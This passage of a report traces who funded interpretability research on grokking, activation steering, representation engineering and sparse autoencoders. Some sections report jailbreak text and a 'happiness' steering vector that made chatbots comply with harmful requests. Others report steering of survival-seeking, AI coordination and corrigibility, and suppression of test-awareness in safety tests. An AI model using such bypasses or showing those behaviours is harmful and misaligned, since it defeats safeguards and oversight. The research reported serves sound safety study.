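| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The error on new examples hardly changes. |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The error on new examples drops suddenly, and the network's weights shrink sharply. |

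The network therefore builds the general algorithm over thousands of epochs in which its test results don't improve. The results then improve suddenly as weight decay removes the memorised answers. The general algorithm remains because it solves the task with smaller weights.

A serious limitation of the measures is that computing them requires the five frequencies, which the researchers found by studying the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when a network will grok, and that the measures apply only to small networks on this one kind of task.

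The role of weight decay is also less settled than the three-phase account makes it seem. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting), yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example. The noise from training on small random batches may have had a similar effect there, whereas Nanda and colleagues used all the training data at every step.

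### What the research needed

The main network had about 226,000 parameters, judging by the dimensions in the paper, and its full training run covered 40,000 epochs, or about 460 million tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, as for the induction-heads models, gives an estimate of roughly one thirty-millionth of the computing used to train Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model. The team trained many networks, with different designs and random starting points, but the total would still have been within a student's budget. Unlike the research on GPT-2 small, this work didn't need a company to supply a trained model.

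The scarce resource was the time of someone who knew how to reverse-engineer a transformer. According to the contribution notes, Nanda reverse-engineered the network, devised both measures and identified the three phases. Tom Lieberum, who had earlier replicated the induction-heads test, built a minimal version of the problem and was the first to notice the periodic patterns inside the network. Jess Smith ran experiments with other settings.

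The other two authors, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt, were at the University of California, Berkeley. Chan extended the analysis to other small transformers and did much of the writing. Nanda later commented that Chan also did almost all the work of getting the paper through peer review, which greatly improved the writing and experiments. Steinhardt edited the text and suggested framing the results around progress measures.

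### What "independent" meant here

Nanda, Lieberum and Smith describe themselves in the paper as independent researchers. If each author counts equally, 60% of the paper was independent work and 40% came from Berkeley. Nanda and Lieberum alone wrote the post from the previous August.

The source of 60% of the funding is unknown, and researchers' own savings could have covered all, some or none of that share. The paper's acknowledgments mention no grant, and ICLR, where it appeared, didn't require a funding statement. Berkeley presumably paid Chan and Steinhardt.

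There is slightly more evidence about Nanda than about the other two. In *Interlude*, a short blog post announcing the first results, Nanda reported leaving Anthropic "a few months ago" and taking time off since then while doing some independent research. Someone who takes time off after leaving a well-paid job is probably living on savings, but the post doesn't mention money, and Nanda could also have had a grant.

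Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant to Nanda for independent research on interpretability. The grant appears to date from January 2023, five months after the forum post. If so, the money was probably not available when Nanda made the main discovery. The grant description also doesn't mention grokking.

The timing is also odd because the grant seems too large for the time Nanda had left as an independent researcher. When the AI risk podcast AXRP interviewed Nanda for an episode released in February 2023, Nanda was still independent but about to join DeepMind. If the January date is right, Nanda had only a month or so of independence left. At the rate of Arthur Conmy's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) later that year, about $8,700 a month, $70,000 would last eight months. The grant may therefore have covered work already done, possibly including the paper on grokking. It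 may also have paid for the teaching materials Nanda was producing at the time. Without the terms of the grant, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

Another funder could have helped earlier, most obviously the LTFF. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023) lists the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, which covers the whole period. But 52 of the fund's 327 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to report their grants publicly, so someone missing from the list could still have had a grant. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so an LTFF grant would have come partly from the same donors.

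The paper also thanks the Schelling Residency for providing "an excellent research environment" while Nanda wrote up the results. It is unknown who funded the residency, or whether it also covered living costs.

So it would be wrong to record this paper as either self-funded or an Open Philanthropy project. Savings are the most likely source of funding for Nanda's work up to August 2022, but that is a guess based on one blog post. There is even less evidence about how Lieberum and Smith were funded.

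### Anthropic's mentorship

Nanda is much more specific about Anthropic's help, thanking its interpretability team in the acknowledgments, and Chris Olah above all, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". Nanda had co-written both of the company's induction-heads papers. The grokking paper takes its notation from the first and, by its own account, draws heavily on the techniques in both.

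The claim about Nanda's year of training is believable. Power and colleagues had seen the circle in their plots but did not pursue it, while Nanda had learned in a job how to trace such a pattern through a transformer's weights. Still, acknowledgments are often generous, and nobody can test what Nanda would have done without that training.

Anthropic's mentorship is therefore a borrowed input, like a free model. It is harder to account for because a model can be cited and has a rough cost, while people take their training with them when they leave. Anthropic paid Nanda to work on its own research, not to prepare for a project elsewhere. Adding part of his salary to the cost of the grokking paper would mean choosing arbitrarily how much of the year to count. Leaving it out would make the paper look as if it had cost only a few months of one person's savings.

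Other organisations contributed smaller amounts of staff time. The paper's acknowledgements list 35 people who gave feedback, including Nelson Elhage of Anthropic, Jeff Wu of OpenAI, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, and Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

This reverses Conmy's case, since a company paid for Nanda's training and the first major result afterwards came from outside it.

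### MIT and Google DeepMind

University researchers were working on grokking at the same time. A team led by Ziming Liu at MIT had already built simplified examples in 2022 and mapped which training settings led to memorising, prompt generalisation or grokking. A second MIT paper, *Omnigrok* (2022), offered an explanation that doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm.

One explanation of grokking concerns the overall size of a network's weights. A network can fit its training data with weights of almost any size above a certain threshold, but it does well on new data only when they are near that threshold. A network that starts with large weights therefore memorises its training data quickly, then begins to generalise once its weights have slowly shrunk to near the threshold. The MIT researchers used this account to produce grokking in networks trained on handwritten digits, film reviews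 and molecules, though the effect was weaker than in arithmetic and the setup was somewhat unusual.

*Omnigrok* covers more kinds of data than the paper by Nanda and colleagues, but explains less about what a particular network has learned. The two accounts are compatible, since in both, weight decay slowly moves the network away from memorisation. MIT presumably paid for its team's work, but that doesn't show how much of the money came from public grants, foundations or companies.

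A later MIT paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, found that some networks trained on modular addition use the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, rather than rotating one number by the other. Modest changes in a network's design can determine which method it learns. The 2023 analysis is right about the networks it examined, but it describes one of at least two algorithms that networks can learn for modular addition.

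Google DeepMind contributed a theory of why grokking happens. Barez and colleagues summarise it as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in how efficiently they use the network's weights. Memorising more examples takes more weight, while a general rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. If, to use invented numbers, memorising took one unit of weight per example and the rule took 2,000 units in total, weight decay would favour the rule with 3,000 examples and memorisation with 1,000.

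The theory led to two predictions that Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind confirmed. If a network that has grokked continues training on a much smaller set of examples, it should go back to memorising, which they call ungrokking. Near the crossover point, a network should end up generalising only partly, which they call semi-grokking. Predicting new behaviour is stronger evidence than the progress measures provide, because they only explain a training run afterwards. Google presumably paid for this work. Varma had also given feedback on the paper by Nanda and colleagues, and Nanda lists that paper among the work the DeepMind study built on.

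### How the result looks now

Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still treat grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures. Researchers have proposed many other ways to detect or explain the transition, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of measurements on grokking networks, cites more than a dozen. Some look for early-warning signs in the geometry of the network's error, which might remove the need to know the final algorithm. Another describes "anti-grokking", in which a network that has generalised loses the ability late in training. If that proves common, cleanup is not always the final stage. The audit's funding source is unknown.

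In the later comment, Nanda is proud of the original result as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but argues that people overrate it. The techniques were specific to modular addition and aren't very useful on real models. Grokking itself is fragile, and slightly more or less data makes a network generalise or memorise straight away. Nanda credits much of the paper's influence to the choice of a puzzle from OpenAI that machine learning researchers already cared about, and calls that choice partly accidental.

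| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: Power and colleagues | OpenAI | Investors and donors | Standard transformer design | Inferred |
| First explanation: Nanda and Lieberum | Unknown, possibly Nanda's savings | Unknown | OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic's methods and mentorship | Unknown |
| Landmark paper: Nanda and colleagues | Unknown for three authors; UC Berkeley for two | Unknown; university funds | The same, plus the Schelling Residency | Unknown for three, inferred for two |
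| Nanda's independent research in general | Open Philanthropy ($70,000) | Donors | Anthropic's mentorship | Documented, but not tied to this paper |
| Weight-size explanation: *Omnigrok* | MIT | University funds, possibly grants | OpenAI's discovery | Inferred |
| Circuit-efficiency theory | Google DeepMind | Company revenue | OpenAI's discovery, the analysis by Nanda and colleagues | Inferred |
| Audit: *At-Grok Is Not Converged* | Unknown | Unknown | Earlier grokking research | Unknown |

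## Who paid for activation steering and representation engineering?

Activation steering and representation engineering each had more than one funder. The ideas came mostly from outside the AI safety movement, at companies, universities and a non-profit institute, while donors worried about AI risk paid for much of the work that made them popular. The split is uncertain, partly because two independent researchers who worked on a central steering paper didn't report how they supported themselves, as Nanda and Lieberum didn't for the grokking work.

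### How steering works

Most of the research on circuits tries to explain what a network does. Activation steering changes what it does, without retraining:

1. Run the model on a text with some property, for instance the word "Love", and record the activations at one layer. Call them *h*₊.
2. Do the same with a contrasting text, such as "Hate", to get *h*₋.
3. Subtract one from the other. The result, *v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋, is the steering vector.
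4. While the model writes something new, add the vector to its activations *h* at that layer: *h*′ = *h* + *c*·*v*. The number *c* sets the strength, and a negative *c* pushes the opposite way.

The subtraction helps because it cancels what the two words share. Suppose a model kept only two numbers per token, one for how positive the text is and one for its topic. "Love" might give (3, 1) and "Hate" (−1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the topic and leaves *v* = (4, 0). If the model is halfway through an unkind sentence about food, at (−1, 2), adding half of *v* moves it to (1, 2), so the sentence turns kind but is still about food.

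Real models keep far more numbers per token, and nobody labels them. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used OpenAI's GPT-2-XL, which keeps 1,600. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team printed the most compelling of three attempts for demonstrations like this, so they don't show how well steering usually works.

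The strength *c* needs tuning. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, had earlier used a closely related method to reverse the tone of restaurant reviews:

| Strength | "the desserts were very bland" | "the taste is excellent!" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | "the desserts were very tasty" | Repeats "bitter taste" over and over |
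| 2.0 | "the desserts were very tasty" | "the taste is unpleasant" |

Nobody trained these models with extra vectors added to their activations, and Turner and colleagues were surprised that steering worked. It most likely works because networks represent features as directions, as the toy models of superposition assume. If so, adding *v* strengthens one feature and mostly leaves the others unchanged. Steering is also better evidence for that assumption than detecting a direction, because it shows that moving the activations along the direction changes the output.

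### Reading a concept as well as changing it

Representation engineering adds a way to detect which concepts a model is representing. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, divided the programme into reading and control. To read truthfulness, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. Show the model a set of statements and ask how much truthfulness each contains.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt.
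3. Subtract the activations within pairs of statements, and find the direction along which these differences vary most.
4. Score a new statement by taking the dot product of its activations with that direction (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results).

Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The researchers needed labels only to choose a layer and find which end of the direction meant "true". In the invented example, where *v* is (4, 0), the unkind sentence at (−1, 2) scores −4 and the kind one at (1, 2) scores 4.

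Control then uses the direction to change the model. Zou and colleagues tried three operations. The table shows each one applied to the unkind sentence with half of *v*, or (2, 0).

| Operation | Effect | (−1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Pushes every input the same way | (1, 2) |
| Amplify | Pushes each input further the way it already leans | (−3, 2) |
| Remove | Deletes the concept from the activations | (0, 2) |

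Amplifying a direction is useful when the right response depends on the input. Vicuna, an open chatbot, refused only 16% of harmful requests when the researchers appended text designed to defeat its safety training. Amplifying the direction for harmfulness raised refusals to 83%, and the chatbot still followed 92% of harmless instructions, down from 98%. Adding the direction instead worked about as well against this attack, but it did worse when there was no attack because the model refused more harmless requests.

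The terms "activation steering" and "representation engineering" overlap because both cover controlling a model by adding a vector to its activations. Zou and colleagues use "representation engineering" more broadly, to include reading a model's representations and fine-tuning small add-ons to the model until they reproduce a vector's effect. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, treat "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as two names for one set of techniques.

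Zou and colleagues also presented their programme as an alternative to the search for circuits. They called it "top-down" because it starts from a concept such as honesty and ignores the individual components. They argued that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work, and that networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain if each circuit has a fixed job. The indirect-object-identification circuit, for example, has backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed. But finding a direction for honesty doesn't explain how a model computes honesty or uses it, which is what circuit research tries to do.

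### The Allen Institute's steering vectors

The vector arithmetic used in steering is older than large language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect steering vectors to the enthusiasm for word2vec, a method Google researchers published in 2013 for turning words into lists of numbers. In the standard example, taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Turner and colleagues note that by 2016 researchers could make an image generator's faces smile by moving along a direction in its latent space. They also cite the Plug and Play Language Model of 2019, which used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations towards a topic or tone.

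Subramani and colleagues applied the term "steering vector" to language models in 2022. They tested whether adding a single vector could make the smallest GPT-2 write any sentence they chose. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it in small steps to make the model produce the sentence. When they added the vector in the middle layers, the output scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. The score was 34 when they added it at the model's input and 7 at its output.

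Strings of random tokens were harder to recover than real sentences, so the method must have relied partly on what the model had learned about language, rather than simply storing the sentences in the vectors. For the restaurant reviews, the team averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences and subtracted the average of 100 negative ones. This is already the subtraction in the formula above, except that the researchers first had to train a vector for every sentence.

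Two of the three authors worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and the third worked at a company, Arrive Bio. The main text names no funder, so one can only infer that their employers paid. If so, philanthropy funded most of this work, but the money didn't come from the donors behind Redwood Research or MATS. The main outside resource was again OpenAI's free model.

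### Harvard and Turner's team in 2023

Two teams then found ways to avoid training the vectors. Turner's team described activation addition in a 2023 forum post. That June, *Inference-Time Intervention*, a Harvard paper by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), presented a similar method and cited the post. Turner's team describes the Harvard work as independent of its own.

Li and colleagues wanted models to give more truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. For every attention head in Meta's LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many did no better than chance. They then shifted the activations of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes in the "true" direction as the model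 wrote its answer.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score reflects both how truthful and how informative the answers were, although the paper's abstract calls it truthfulness. If it measured only truthfulness, a model could score perfectly by always replying "I have no comment", and stronger steering did produce more such replies. The best steering direction the team tried was the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. It raised plain LLaMA's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the more elaborate direction from the probe raised it to 34.8%.

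All five authors were at Harvard, and they acknowledge partial support from two US National Science Foundation grants, which are taxpayer money. Harvard presumably paid the rest. One author, Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote the toy-models paper, may have had income from Google as well.

Turner and colleagues' method needs two short prompts and no probes. Adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised how often GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings after a neutral opening from about 2% to over 90%. A later version of the paper adds tests on newer models. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, about 8% below the best rival method's score. It also made OPT switch a film review from negative to positive 56% of the time, compared with 45% without steering, though the text became noticeably less fluent.

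The experiments ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so computing can't have cost much. The expense was the authors' time, and the seven authors list six different affiliations:

- Alexander Matt Turner, who led the team, and David Udell were independent.
- Lisa Thiergart was at the donor-funded Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Ulisse Mini was at MATS.
- Gavin Leech was at the University of Bristol.
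- Juan Vazquez, who ran the later tests, was at Arb Research, a consultancy.
- Monte MacDiarmid, who wrote most of the main software library, was at Anthropic.

The paper thanks many people for comments but names no funder. By author count, 29% of it was independent work with no documented payer. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is the most likely source for Turner because it had supported his AI alignment research before, but the paper does not link a grant to this project. There is even less evidence about who funded Udell. Affiliations are also unreliable evidence here, since a December 2023 paper lists Turner at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley.

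### Contrastive Activation Addition

The December paper was the one by Panickssery and colleagues, with Turner as the last author. It says bluntly that the earlier method did not work consistently across behaviours and depended too much on the choice of prompt. The remedy was to average over hundreds of pairs:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ₊ − *h*ᵢ₋)

Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. In one pair, "A" accepts a proposed change to how the model talks and "B" refuses it. Because everything else is the same, most of what is irrelevant to the behaviour cancels out, and averaging removes much of the remaining noise.

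The team tested seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy was an exception, as adding its vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, although the method did affect sycophancy in open-ended replies. Steering had only small side effects on a general knowledge test, where the model's average probability for the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

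Making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one graphics card. The work also relied on inputs worth far more than that computing time: Meta's models, question sets published by Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote some of the questions and graded the open-ended replies.

Three of the six authors list Anthropic, and the others list Harvard, the University of Göttingen and the Berkeley centre. Counting affiliations would make the paper half corporate. But the authors also thank "the MATS team for their support with this project", which suggests that some of them did at least part of the work as participants on a stipend. As with Arthur Conmy's later papers, the company listed may have hired people after donors had already paid for their research.

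### The Center for AI Safety's paper

Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering* in October 2023, between the two steering papers. Their main result was again on TruthfulQA, where control raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model. Reading gave a larger gain. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, the reading vector identified the right answer in up to 69.8% of cases, compared with 29.9% under the standard procedure. The researchers concluded that the model often represents the truth but writes something else.

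They ran similar experiments on many other concepts. Llama 2 normally refused all 500 harmful instructions in a test set. It complied with all of them when they added a "happiness" vector, while adding "sadness" made no difference. In another test, subtracting a direction for memorised text reduced exact completions of famous quotations from 89.3% to 37.9%, but the model's accuracy in giving the years of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. The range of concepts tested probably contributed more to the paper's influence than any single score.

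"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" has 21 authors. Eleven list the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and four of those also list a university. Nine list only universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC Berkeley, and one lists EleutherAI. If each author counts equally and double affiliations are split evenly, universities account for 52% of the authorship, the center for 43% and EleutherAI for 5%.

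That probably understates the center's role. The first author, Andy Zou, belonged to both the center and Carnegie Mellon, and the last author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the center. Three of the five authors marked as equal contributors list only a university, and it is unknown whether the center also paid them. The main text names no funder, so every payer here is inferred.

### Where MATS, the LTFF and the center got their money

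Much of the donated money behind these papers came from the same few people. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has been one of the main supporters of MATS, including through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It also supplied nearly half of the LTFF's money in 2022.

The Center for AI Safety received general-support grants of several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in both 2022 and 2023, and several million dollars from the FTX group in 2022. The fortunes behind both funders had also helped finance Anthropic, so representation engineering, an alternative to the search for circuits, was partly funded by the same money as Anthropic's papers on induction heads and toy models.

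As with Redwood, the funding was for general support, so its link to any particular paper is an inference. The center also campaigns on AI policy, runs courses, and provides computing to other researchers.

### Belinkov's objection

Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel, welcomed *Representation Engineering* as important work when it came out, but added on social media that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who quote the post, explain that the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines for comparison. They report no reply from Zou and colleagues.

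Belinkov had a personal stake in the question. Academic language researchers had been training probes on activations since about 2015, and Belinkov wrote a well-known review of that work. Barez and colleagues date its heyday to 2016–2019. Belinkov also co-wrote a 2019 paper, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, whose title is close to the phrase "reading and control".

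The objection is only partly fair to the paper as it now reads. Zou and colleagues cite Belinkov's review, several papers on erasing concepts from activations, and both steering methods from earlier in 2023. They also say they are characterising an "emerging area", not that they invented it. But their discussion of related work leaves out Subramani and colleagues, who had already shown the basic arithmetic in a language model. They also write in their introduction that the view of cognition behind their approach "currently has no analogue in machine learning", which is hard to defend because many researchers had spent years studying concepts as patterns across many neurons.

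Missing baselines matter more than missing citations, because readers can't tell how much of a gain is new if a paper compares its method only with weak alternatives. Zou and colleagues did compare their method with one probing method from 2022 and with direct questions to the model, so the gain over standard scoring is real. But those comparisons don't show how much of that gain an older, well-tuned probe would have achieved.

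The dispute affects which funders get credit, as well as which researchers. Philanthropists concerned about AI safety have a weak claim to the idea of steering. Google, Ai2 and publicly funded academics had already supplied most of its parts, and the Harvard team, helped by public funding, developed much the same method as Turner's. The two teams did so within months of each other, so someone would probably have published the method in 2023 even without donations to AI safety.

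These donors have a much better claim to the method's spread. Researchers they probably supported simplified it enough for anyone with one graphics card to try. These researchers applied it to behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as deception and sycophancy, and gave the field its lasting name. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still organises it around reading and control. The conference version of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Nina Rimsky (also known as Nina Panickssery), Gabrieli and colleagues, appeared at ACL, the main academic venue for language processing, where Belinkov had wanted the newcomers to publish.

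### Is steering better than asking?

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with the obvious alternative, telling the model what to do, in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The figures are the average probabilities the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Instruction only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
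| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector alone beat the instruction alone for four of the seven behaviours, and using both gave the highest figure for five. The researchers concede they tried only a few instructions and that better ones might have closed the gap.

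Li and colleagues found prompting more effective than steering. LLaMA scored 49.5% on TruthfulQA when a few sample questions and answers preceded each question, 43.5% with steering, and 51.4% with both. Turner and colleagues found the reverse with OPT, where a prompt asking for less toxic text raised toxicity from 0.134 to 0.200. But OPT wasn't trained to follow instructions, so prompting was bound to do poorly.

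Models have become much better at following instructions since then, which favours prompting. By 2025, broader comparisons on open models had shown that a good prompt steered them better than an added vector. Simple averaged differences in activations still detected concepts well, so representation engineering has held up better as a way to read models than as a way to control them.

Steering still has some practical advantages. Researchers can adjust its strength continuously, and it can reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show when asked. This makes it more useful for testing models than for everyday control.

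### Companies take over

AI companies now pay for some of the most visible steering research. In 2025, Anthropic published work on persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The researchers found each vector by comparing a model told to show a trait with the same model told to avoid it. They used the vectors to monitor traits, suppress them, and flag training data likely to strengthen them. The lead authors were on a fellowship programme that Anthropic pays for, and they experimented on open models from Alibaba and Meta.

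Anthropic also steered its own Claude models during safety tests that year. Its researchers suppressed internal representations associated with being tested and checked whether the models then behaved worse. Some of this work used features found with sparse autoencoders rather than with contrasting prompts.

Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests because steering requires access to a model's activations, which Turner and colleagues note that companies' public interfaces generally don't provide. An independent researcher with one graphics card can steer an open model, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can steer a closed one. So for the most capable closed models, the company either pays for the research or decides who may do it.

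The payers for activation steering were:

| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steering vectors: Subramani and colleagues | Ai2; Arrive Bio for one author | Donors; company funds | GPT-2, arithmetic on word vectors | Inferred |
| Inference-time intervention: Li and colleagues | National Science Foundation (in part), Harvard | Taxpayers; university funds | LLaMA, Alpaca, TruthfulQA | Documented for the grants, inferred for Harvard |
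| Landmark paper: Turner and colleagues | Unknown for two authors, possibly the LTFF for Turner; five organisations for the rest | Donors, investors, university funds | GPT-2-XL, OPT, earlier steering vectors | Unknown for two, inferred for five |
| Contrastive Activation Addition: Panickssery and colleagues | Anthropic, three universities, MATS | Investors, university funds, donors | Llama 2, GPT-4, Anthropic's question sets | Documented for MATS's support, otherwise inferred |
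| Persona vectors | Anthropic | Investors and customers | Open models from Alibaba and Meta | Inferred |

For representation engineering, there is less to record:

| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work on probes | Mostly universities | Not traced here | Various language models | Inferred |
| Landmark paper: Zou and colleagues | Center for AI Safety, universities, EleutherAI | Donors, including Open Philanthropy and FTX; university funds | Llama 2, Vicuna, probing and steering methods | Inferred |

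## Who paid for sparse autoencoders?

Two papers made sparse autoencoders famous in autumn 2023. Donors paid for most of one, and Anthropic paid for the other. Both teams followed a preliminary report from Conjecture, a venture-backed start-up that had adapted a method university neuroscientists developed in the 1990s. Google later paid for hundreds of free sparse autoencoders, and then for one of the most influential negative results about them.

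### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features in superposition, several features share each neuron, and no single neuron shows which of them are present. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them again, using only the first network's activations *x*:

1. Encode the activations as a longer list, *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). Each entry of *f* is supposed to stand for one feature.
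2. Decode the list by giving each entry its own direction *d*ᵢ and adding them up, *x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.
3. Train the weights to minimise *L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the size of *f*, which pushes most entries to zero, and *α* sets how strong it is.

Nobody labels the features in advance. Researchers name them afterwards by reading the texts on which each entry is active.

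Suppose two neurons represent three features, French text, legal text and recipes, arranged in a triangle like the ones in the toy models. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so its value alone does little to show which features are present. An autoencoder with three entries can use these directions as the rows of *W*, with *b* set to zero. In the table, every feature has a strength of 2 when it is present.

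| Input | Neurons (*x*) | *Wx* | *f* | Decoded (*x̂*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Legal text | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| Recipe | (−1, −1.73) | (−1, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) |
| French legal text | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

In the first three rows, exactly one entry is active and the reconstruction is perfect. The penalty matters because other lists would reconstruct the legal text equally well. For example, (1, 3, 1) also decodes to (−1, 1.73), since the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. But its entries sum to 5 instead of 2, so the penalty makes training favour (0, 2, 0). The last row shows that when two features occur together, this autoencoder identifies both but gives them only half their true strength. The method therefore depends on features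 being rare enough that few are present at once.

### From the visual cortex to transformers

Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of research on sparse coding. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, looked for a set of components that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of nature photographs. They found short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. A year later they extended the method to sets with more components than the image has dimensions, which superposition requires. Cornell presumably paid them, and it's unclear how much of the money came from public grants.

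The Princeton team that first described superposition had already used sparse coding on word embeddings. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Yann LeCun and Olshausen, who had helped invent sparse coding 25 years earlier, applied it to BERT, a transformer language model that Google had released. They learned a single dictionary (a set of feature directions) for the activations of all the model's layers. They worked at UC Berkeley, Facebook and New York University, so university and company money presumably paid for the work. Academics had therefore tried the basic idea on a language model before any AI safety organisation took it up.

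### Conjecture's preliminary report

In *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) asked whether a much simpler method than classic sparse coding would be enough. They worked at Conjecture and were responding to Anthropic's toy models paper, published three months earlier.

They generated artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions, then trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer on this data. It recovered the true features, which surprised them, because an autoencoder could in principle have rebuilt the data well from the wrong directions. It still worked when the penalty varied by almost a factor of ten, and when the dictionary was up to eight times as large as the true number of features.

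The results were much less clear on real activations, which came from a small language model the team had trained itself. Several measurements looked so different from those on the artificial data that the team couldn't tell whether it had found real features. It also warned that the method might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. That warning relied on a tentative estimate that a model with 256 dimensions had over 100,000 features, and Sharkey later regretted publishing the number.

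Investors paid for this work, as they did at Anthropic. Conjecture (2022) announced venture capital backers including Sam Bankman-Fried, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, and Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Bankman-Fried was also one of Anthropic's largest early investors. Conjecture raised about $10 million that year. Plural, a European investment firm, also lists the company as an investment. Conjecture's founders kept complete control of the company and chose to sell products because they believed this would let them grow quickly and still do alignment research.

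Conjecture also received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), but it was for a conference, not this research. Even a documented grant can be hard to interpret. According to Bergal and colleagues, an organisation with flexible money can ask donors to fund its most attractive project and spend what it saves on something else. The fund manager therefore treated the grant as only about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been.

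The company's code was proprietary, so outsiders had to rewrite it. *Replication*, a forum post of June 2023, reproduced the results on artificial data and shared new code for anyone to use. It also mentions a replication by Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had commented on a draft of the original report. By then Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had left Conjecture, which had moved to a different research programme. Their work on the subject had slowed before that, and *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, from April 2023, says they had found little time for it.

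Sharkey later estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months, and saw its influence as support for Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, unpolished results. An author's own estimate is weak evidence, but both papers from autumn 2023 credit the report.

### The paper from outside the large companies

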